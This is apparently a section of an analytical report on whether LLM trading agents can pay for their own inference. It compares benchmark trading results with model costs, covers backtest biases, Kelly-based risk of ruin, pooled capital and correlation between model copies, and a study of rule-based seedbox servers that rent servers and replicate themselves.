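Barton and colleagues found that 43% of positions would have shown a gain of at least 3% at some point in the 24 hours after entry, but almost half of these closed at a loss. They conclude that the agents failed to keep gains that were within reach.

Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If prices moved at random with the hourly volatilities in the table, about 42% of positions would touch a 3% gain within 24 hours. Nobody can tell in advance when the best moment to sell will be, so these missed gains aren't evidence that a better trader could have captured them.

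Attaching a bracket to each position, which closes it automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, would have added an average of 0.39% per position, with a margin of error of about 0.18 points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. If prices move purely at random, a bracket narrows the spread of results without changing their average before costs, so a gain of this size may be particular to those seven weeks.

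The bracket's 0.39% improvement is still large compared with the cost of inference. It is worth $19.50 on a $5,000 position, while the fleet's decisions, about 32 per round trip, cost around $0.63 at qwen3.7-plus prices. An agent with $1,000 would hold positions a tenth as large, so the bracket would add $1.95 for the same inference cost.

None of the 16 exit rules in the study made the fleet profitable. The best rule lost an average of 0.095% per position, or $0.48 on a $500 position, and the cost of inference would more than double that loss. Software can also fail to place the protection. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without protection.

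Real losses would probably have been larger than the simulated ones, because the simulator filled every order at the current price with no slippage, charged no funding, and liquidated positions only after prices had moved about twice as far as Hyperliquid would allow. Paper trades also don't move prices, so the simulation could not reproduce the crowding that the agents in Terminal Pro caused with real money.

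### Currencies, options and football

*Testing AI in the Real World*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reports on a trading test in calmer markets. Ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and had six weeks to trade major currencies, precious metals and the S&P 500. They had the same tools and leverage limits but no set strategy. According to the announcement, the markets were live, but it is unclear whether the money was real.

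Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished close to where it started. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades. DeepSeek and Claude lost money, and the researchers found no sign that trading more often improved returns. The models that did best on the university's reasoning tests did not necessarily trade best.

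Six weeks is still a short test. Among ten traders with no edge and a volatility of 20% a year, the best would finish about 10% ahead on average, almost exactly Qwen's result. HKU Business School itself warns against reading the figures as a measure of long-term ability.

*LiveOption* includes newer models. When they bought put options, which gain value if the underlying price falls, their gains and losses were small. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra made about $800 on 286 trades that cost $66,800 in total. That is about $2.80 a trade, which would cover the model's inference if it cost less than that per trade. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about $1,600 on 363 trades. Part of any profit may be due to falling prices during the test period.

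*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on football betting in a simulation of the 2023–24 Premier League season, with the goal of maximising the long-term growth of their bankroll. According to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), the test covered eight leading systems, and models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money over the season. A bettor with no edge can limit such losses by staking little or nothing, as Kelly's rule recommends.

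### Trading results beside the inference bill

Alpha Arena and the Hong Kong test used much larger accounts than the $1,000 in the running example. The next table scales their results, and those of Terminal Pro, to $1,000 and compares them with the estimated inference bill for the same period. The estimates use autumn 2026 prices, with off-peak DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the cheap model and Claude Fable 5.2 as the frontier model.

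| Account | Period | Trading result on $1,000 | Inference, cheap model | Inference, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Qwen3-Max | 17 days | +$223 | $26 | $1,570 |
| Alpha Arena, DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 days | +$49 | $26 | $1,570 |
| Alpha Arena, average of six | 17 days | about −$290 | $26 | $1,570 |
| Terminal Pro, median vault | 21 days | −$508 | $4.50 | $266 |
| Hong Kong, Qwen3.5 Plus | 6 weeks | +$99 | $8 | $461 |
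| Hong Kong, DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 weeks | −$151 | $8 | $461 |

The estimates for Alpha Arena assume one 12,000-token call every two and a half minutes. Those for Hong Kong assume one such call every 15 minutes on weekdays, since the university doesn't give the schedule. The Terminal Pro figures use its actual usage of about 70 billion tokens, or 20 million per vault, and assume five input tokens for every output token. A model that reasons at length would cost more.

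Calls to a cheap model cost little compared with the trading gains or losses, and the profitable accounts could have covered them. Calls to a frontier model would have cost more than a $1,000 account earned, even with a 22% gain in 17 days. Qwen3-Max actually had $10,000, and its profit of about $2,230 would have covered the calls.

Losing agents would have failed even if inference had been free. At qwen3.7-plus prices, the DXAP fleet's decisions up to 26 July would have cost about $3,300, or 1.5% of its trading losses. The median Terminal Pro vault would have reduced an agent's $1,000 to $492, enough to pay the middle bill for less than five months, whereas the full $1,000 would have lasted ten.

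### Whether the model's decisions pay for themselves

An account can grow even if the model contributes nothing. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and makes $100 in a month when holding the same coins would have made $80. Its decisions added $20, so if inference cost $57, the owner would have been $37 better off just holding the coins.

Duan and colleagues built a tool called TradeLens to make this kind of comparison. It uses the agent's trading records, logs of what the model did and details of how the developers deployed it to reconstruct the sequence of trades, trace profit and cost to their causes, and diagnose why an agent does or doesn't pay for itself. Cost here means everything spent on using the model, including its reasoning, tool use, memory retrieval and repeated decisions. Profit includes only what the model's decisions added.

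DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, while the main problem for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was that it lost money through its decisions about when to buy and sell. This difference matters to a developer because an agent with good timing might improve if it traded a better list of assets, but one with bad timing would do better to trade less.

The effects of capital, trading frequency and agent design depended entirely on the value of the model's timing. If a model's decisions add 1% a month, they cover $57 of inference on a bankroll of $5,700 or more. If they subtract 1% a month, a larger bankroll only increases the loss. Trading more often likewise creates more chances to gain from good timing or lose from bad timing.

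Alpha Arena's published returns aren't enough on their own for this kind of analysis. Sina notes that the first season had no Bitcoin benchmark, so we can't tell from the returns how much of a gain or loss came from the market. Nof1 plans to add accounts that buy and hold, and others that follow a simple trend rule.

### Why backtests don't remove the wait

Testing an agent on past prices is quicker than years of live trading, but it can mislead when the agent uses a language model. The model may have learned during training what happened after each test date, even if the test gives it only the news available on that date.

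*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies and found that none fully dealt with this problem. Of the 14 studies that should have accounted for trading costs, seven did so partly and seven not at all. Ten studies used real market prices and gave full dates, but eight of them had no continuous test lasting at least a year.

Choosing the best version of an agent by its test results adds another bias. *FinMem*, one of the systems in the review, chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test. Its developers repeated the test several times, which measures random variation but does not correct for this bias.

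Xu and colleagues also cite a reproduction of *TradingAgents*, a system in which several language models play the roles of analysts and traders. The reproduction covered five stocks over one year and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. A live record would take about 22 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 at a ratio of 0.43, and 83 years at 0.22.

How developers split the data can also inflate scores. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* describes tests in December 2026 of agents that ranked futures contracts. Their scores measured how well the predicted order matched the real one. In 26 of 28 runs, scores on randomly chosen days were more than 0.2 higher than scores on a private test. The gaps were smaller when the developers tested in date order. Neighboring days tend to be similar, so an agent trained on Monday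 and Wednesday already has much of the information it needs to predict Tuesday.

### What depends on older models

None of these live records comes from a frontier model released in autumn 2026. Alpha Arena's first season and every Terminal Pro vault used models from 2025. Most agents in the DXAP fleet ran qwen3.7-plus. The Hong Kong test began in April 2026 with the models available then. Nof1 had not started its second full season by late November.

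The finding that agents lack an edge therefore applies only to the models and prompts tested. Claude Fable 5 also showed no edge in DX's replay test, and it changed its choice in 35% of cases when given the same situation again. Its successor, or a model trained specifically to trade, could do better.

Other findings depend less on the model. A newer model would incur the same fees and, if it followed the same settings, would use the same leverage on calm and volatile assets. It would also take as long to distinguish its skill from luck. If a model with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 started trading in December 2026, its expected t-statistic would reach 2 only in December 2027, and newer models will probably have replaced it by then.

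## Changing the terms: a smaller bill, delayed withdrawals and shared capital

An agent with $1,000 that trades at half Kelly and accepts a 10% chance of ever running out needs a Sharpe ratio of about 3 to pay the middle bill of $100 a month. This assumes that it pays the whole bill from its own bankroll, starting in the first month. It could have a lower Sharpe ratio if it used less inference, if somebody else paid while its bankroll grew, or if it shared capital and costs with other agents. The examples below use half Kelly and the 10% limit unless noted.

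### A smaller bill

Required capital is proportional to the bill, so cutting the bill tenfold cuts the capital tenfold.

| Sharpe ratio | Capital for $100 a month | Capital for $10 a month | Lower ratio at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $35,000 | $3,500 | 0.16 |
| 1 | $8,700 | $870 | 0.32 |
| 2 | $2,200 | $220 | 0.63 |
| 3 | $970 | $97 | 0.95 |

The last column allows for the possibility that using less inference might lower the Sharpe ratio, S. Required capital is also proportional to 1/S², so a tenfold saving on inference doesn't reduce it if the Sharpe ratio falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With that saving, the lowest workable ratio for an agent with $1,000 drops from 2.95 to 0.93.

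Ten dollars a month pays for a $6 server and $4 of inference. The $4 buys either a decision from qwen3.7-plus every four hours or about ten decisions a month from Claude Fable 5.2. The agent could also have a model write a trading program, which would then run as ordinary software. Writing and testing the program would cost $8 even if it took 50 calls to Fable 5.2 at $0.16 each.

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way, by having the model write a short program that a simulator runs on the daily prices of seven assets. The researchers chose this design because models that picked each trade directly were erratic. The same model made different trades on the same data, even with its randomness setting at zero, and often bought immediately after selling. Instructions to hold positions for a minimum time didn't fully stop this. A program keeps track of its position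 and applies the same rule every time, which removes one source of luck, but the rule may still be bad.

Inference is already cheap for slow strategies. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models rank 100 US stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024, using four calls a day. At their average cost per call, a year of these calls would cost about $5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $9 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $18 with DeepSeek-Flash. But 13 of the 18 simulated portfolios had a negative average return after trading costs, and the best gained 2.2% over the year. On $1,000 that is $22, which would cover the calls to any one of the models but not the $72 server.

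The study mainly tested whether paying for more reasoning improves returns. None of nine year-long comparisons showed a reliable benefit, and in one repeated test DeepSeek lost an extra 0.09% a day when it reasoned. However, the margins of error were too wide for the study to detect a gain of 0.01% a day, which is worth about $25 a year on $1,000, more than most of these models cost to run.

Deciding less often may also reduce the agent's edge. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that delaying agents' actions systematically worsened their results. Its agents on Polymarket relied more on news, while those trading stocks relied more on price trends. A program can calculate a trend without a model, so the stock traders would probably lose less of their edge by calling one rarely. In the DXAP fleet, by contrast, Barton and colleagues found a median return of +0.23% on positions held for at least a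 day and −0.15% on those held for under an hour. That doesn't prove that holding positions longer improves returns, because stop-losses and liquidations close losing positions early.

A program could watch the market and call the model only when something unusual happens. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) tested this idea on engine sensor data. A learned rule called the model at 8.9% of time steps and missed 3.2% of the events. Calling it at 5% of steps, at fixed or random intervals, caught almost none. A rate of 8.9% on a 15-minute trading schedule would cut the middle bill to about $14 a month. However, trading opportunities may not show warning signs in the data as a failing engine does.

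### Cutting the bill only after losses

An agent could spend less on inference when its bankroll is small. Suppose an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2 starts with $1,000 and pays the middle bill, but switches to the low bill of $20 a month whenever it has less than $1,000. If its Sharpe ratio stays at 2, its chance of ever running out of money falls from 43% to about 2%, because the rule removes most of the bill when money is short.

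If the cheaper decisions halve the Sharpe ratio to 1, the chance is 34%. The rule still helps, but it loses most of its benefit.

If the agent stopped inference altogether with $500 left, it could rent its $6-a-month server for almost seven years. However, it could recover its losses only if a program kept trading.

### Letting the bankroll grow first

A sponsor could pay the bill while the agent reinvests all its profit. Freelance work could play the same role, although the agents in the *OpenLife* experiment earned far too little from it. Thorp gives the average time to reach a goal as

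average time = ln(goal ÷ starting bankroll) ÷ growth rate

The logarithm of a tenfold increase is 2.30. At full Kelly the growth rate is S²/2, so the average wait is 4.6 years with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 1.2 years with a ratio of 2. The table also gives the chance of two kinds of loss before the bankroll reaches $10,000. These chances are the same for every Sharpe ratio.

| Stake | S = 0.5 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 3 | Falls to $500 on the way | Loses half from a peak on the way |
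|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 18 years | 4.6 years | 1.2 years | 6 months | 47% | 90% |
| Half Kelly | 25 years | 6.1 years | 1.5 years | 8 months | 12% | 63% |
| Quarter Kelly | 42 years | 10.5 years | 2.6 years | 14 months | 0.8% | 12% |

A sponsor who gives up after any 50% drawdown would abandon most half-Kelly agents before they reached the goal, even though all of them have an edge. The waits also vary widely. At full Kelly with a ratio of 2, the standard deviation is about 13 months, almost as large as the average wait.

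If an agent manages to grow its bankroll before taking on the bill, it is much less likely to run out afterward. With a ratio of 1, an agent that takes on the middle bill at $1,000 has a 99.6% chance of eventually running out, compared with 7% at $10,000.

The sponsor could instead deposit enough money at the start for the agent to pay its own bill. The next table compares the two arrangements for the middle bill, assuming the sponsor stops paying once the agent has the required capital.

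| Sharpe ratio | Capital required | Average wait from $1,000 | Sponsor's payments by then | Deposit that avoids the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $35,000 | 38 years | $45,000 | $34,000 |
| 1 | $8,700 | 5.8 years | $6,900 | $7,700 |
| 2 | $2,200 | 6 months | $620 | $1,200 |
| 3 | $970 | none | $0 | $0 |

With a ratio of 1, the deposit and the monthly payments cost a similar amount, but the deposit stays in the account as capital and the payments are spent. The monthly payments suit a sponsor who doubts the edge, because the sponsor can stop them at any time.

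### Sharing a bill and sharing capital

Any number of account owners can copy the same trades, as long as the strategy has the capacity for their combined capital. If ten owners with $1,000 each do this and split a bill of $100, each pays $10. Their risk of ruin is the same whether they keep separate accounts or combine them, because it depends on the ratio of the bill to the bankroll.

Combining N strategies that have the same Sharpe ratio and independent returns multiplies that ratio by √N, because profit grows in proportion to N but volatility only in proportion to √N. Pooling ten agents that share one edge adds capital but leaves the ratio unchanged. The table applies this to agents that each have $1,000 and a Sharpe ratio of 1.

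| Arrangement | Capital | Yearly bill | Combined Sharpe ratio | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | $1,000 | $1,200 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Ten with the same edge, ten bills | $10,000 | $12,000 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Ten with the same edge, one bill | $10,000 | $1,200 | 1 | 7% |
| Ten with independent edges, ten bills | $10,000 | $12,000 | 3.2 | 7% |
| Ten with independent edges, one bill | $10,000 | $1,200 | 3.2 | 0.01% |

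Pooling identical agents that each pay their own bill achieves nothing. Either sharing one bill or having independent edges is enough to reduce the risk of ruin to 7%, but sharing the bill is far more practical. To fully use the higher Sharpe ratio that independent edges provide, the pool has to stake half Kelly on all ten strategies at once. If each strategy has a volatility of 20% before leverage, the positions add up to 25 times the bankroll, and a sudden 4% loss on all of them would wipe it out. If the pool keeps its total leverage at 2.5, it earns an average of $5,000 a year, which is over four times one shared bill but less than half of ten separate bills.

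### Copies of one model are not independent

Blackjack teams that share a bankroll face the same problem of correlation. Thorp cites an estimate that hands at the same table have a correlation of about 0.5, while hands at different tables are independent. Two players at one table are then worth 1.33 independent players, so teaming up raises their Sharpe ratio by 15%, instead of the 41% they would gain at separate tables.

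Agents that run on the same model may be even more alike, as the herding in the DX fleets suggests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Llama model answered questions and bet on their answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies hardly helped. Across four model families, the correlation was 0.40, which made ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. The researchers traced much of the similarity to preference training, which steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

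The pool of ten agents with ten bills would have a 7% chance of running out of money if the agents' returns were independent. If returns were instead as correlated as results on general-knowledge questions, the chance would be 82% when the agents used different models and 97% when they all used the same one. Correlations on general-knowledge questions are only a rough guide to trading.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to trading. The study gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was still correlated across models, and averaging over any number of them could remove only about half of its variance. More capable models behaved more alike. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike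 two models were, but seven is a small sample for testing that.

Giving agents different trading rules may therefore help more than using models from different providers. In the simulated market of *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), varying the automated trading rules of AI wealth advisers reduced simultaneous forced selling, but mixing providers did not. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends combining language models with ordinary optimisation programs, whose choices don't depend on a language model. Agents with $1,000 each could trade different assets and set their stop-losses at different levels.

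### When one survivor is enough

Someone who runs many agents may need only one to survive. If N agents each fail with probability p, and their results are independent, the chance that all fail is p^N. With a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the middle bill, p is 43%, so the chance that ten such agents all fail is 0.02%. If all ten make the same trades, that chance is still 43%.

A simple model covers the cases between these extremes. Suppose that with probability ρ all the agents share one fate, and that otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then ρ, and

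chance that all fail = ρp + (1 − ρ)p^N

With ρ = 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is 4.3%, about 200 times as high as with full independence.

Splitting money among weak agents is wasteful, even when they are independent. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, only about one in 260 agents that start with $1,000 can pay the middle bill forever. A 90% chance of at least one survivor would require about 600 of them, with $600,000 in total. A single agent with $8,700 has the same chance of surviving.

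Separate wallets protect the group against a theft or a closed account. Qu and colleagues describe a compromise in which each copy has a private wallet and pays part of any surplus into a second wallet that it shares with its developer.

### Servers that pay rent and reproduce

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built software that budgets to keep itself running and to create copies of itself. Each node is a rented server that holds a Bitcoin wallet and distributes freely licensed videos over the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A server costs €98 for 30 days. A person sets up the first node, and fixed rules control all the later ones without a language model.

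Every 12 hours, a node checks its finances:

- With less than two days of rent left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest live node and lets its lease expire.
- With less than 30 days left, it buys more server time if it can.
- If it could pay for a child and still have enough runway, it rents a server for the child, installs the software and hands over 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

The runway a parent must keep depends on an inherited trait called caution, which changes slightly with each generation. At the starting value of caution, the runway is 90 days. The researchers ran the real node software on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the server market, where each simulated day took about 22 seconds.

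In a test without income, the first node received €10,000. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. The money paid for 3,061 days of server time, so a single node that never reproduced could have run for more than eight years.

In a second test, the fleet received income and lasted until the host computer crashed after 510 simulated days. There were 268 births and 190 deaths, and usually 40 to 80 nodes were alive. The median lifespan was only 60 days, but a few rich nodes kept producing replacements. Less cautious nodes reproduced about 50% faster while income was flowing, and they did not die more often when it stopped. The pauses in income may have been too short for caution to help.

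This is good evidence that the software can rent servers, pay for them and reproduce without help. But the researchers supplied the income, so the test shows almost nothing about whether such a fleet could earn enough to cover its costs. They set the income at ten times the rent because the overloaded Bitcoin simulation lost about half of the payments. They paused the income whenever the fleet reached 60 nodes, about as many as their computer could handle.

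A trading fleet would differ in a more basic way, because a parent that gives capital to a child reduces its own profit and creates a second bill. In the simulation, a seedbox's income did not depend on its wealth, so a parent could give money away without earning less. A trading agent with a Sharpe ratio of 2, $2,200 and the middle bill has a 10% chance of ever running out of money. If it splits into two agents, each with $1,100 and a full bill, the chance rises to 37% for each. The chance that both run out is 14% if their results are independent and 37% if they make the same trades, so splitting makes extinction more likely in either case.

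The seedbox's reserve would also be far too small. A trader with a ratio of 2 needs about 22 months of runway after reproducing, and one that kept only 90 days would have a 99% chance of eventually running out.

### Borrowed money and outside investors

A loan allows an agent to take larger positions, but it does not count as bankroll here because the agent must repay it. The half-Kelly figures already assume that the agent can borrow at the ordinary interest rate. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 20% volatility, paying 10 percentage points above that rate would reduce the best leverage from 5 to 2.5 and the fastest possible growth from 50% a year to 22.5%.

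Unsecured lenders would probably charge at least that much. If one borrower in five failed within a year and repaid nothing, a lender would have to charge 25% just to get its money back.

Outside investors accept losses in exchange for most of the profit. Suppose the agent keeps 20% of the profit it makes for them. At half Kelly, its share would cover the middle bill on average with $12,000 of outside money at a Sharpe ratio of 1, or $3,000 at a ratio of 2. But the agent would earn nothing in a losing year, and investors often insist that a manager recover past losses before taking a share of new profits. A fixed fee of 2% a year would be steadier, but covering the same bill would require $60,000 of outside money.

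People sometimes fund agents without a long track record, as the users of DX Terminal Pro did with 4,984 ether. Under a profit-sharing agreement, most of those users would have owed the agents nothing.
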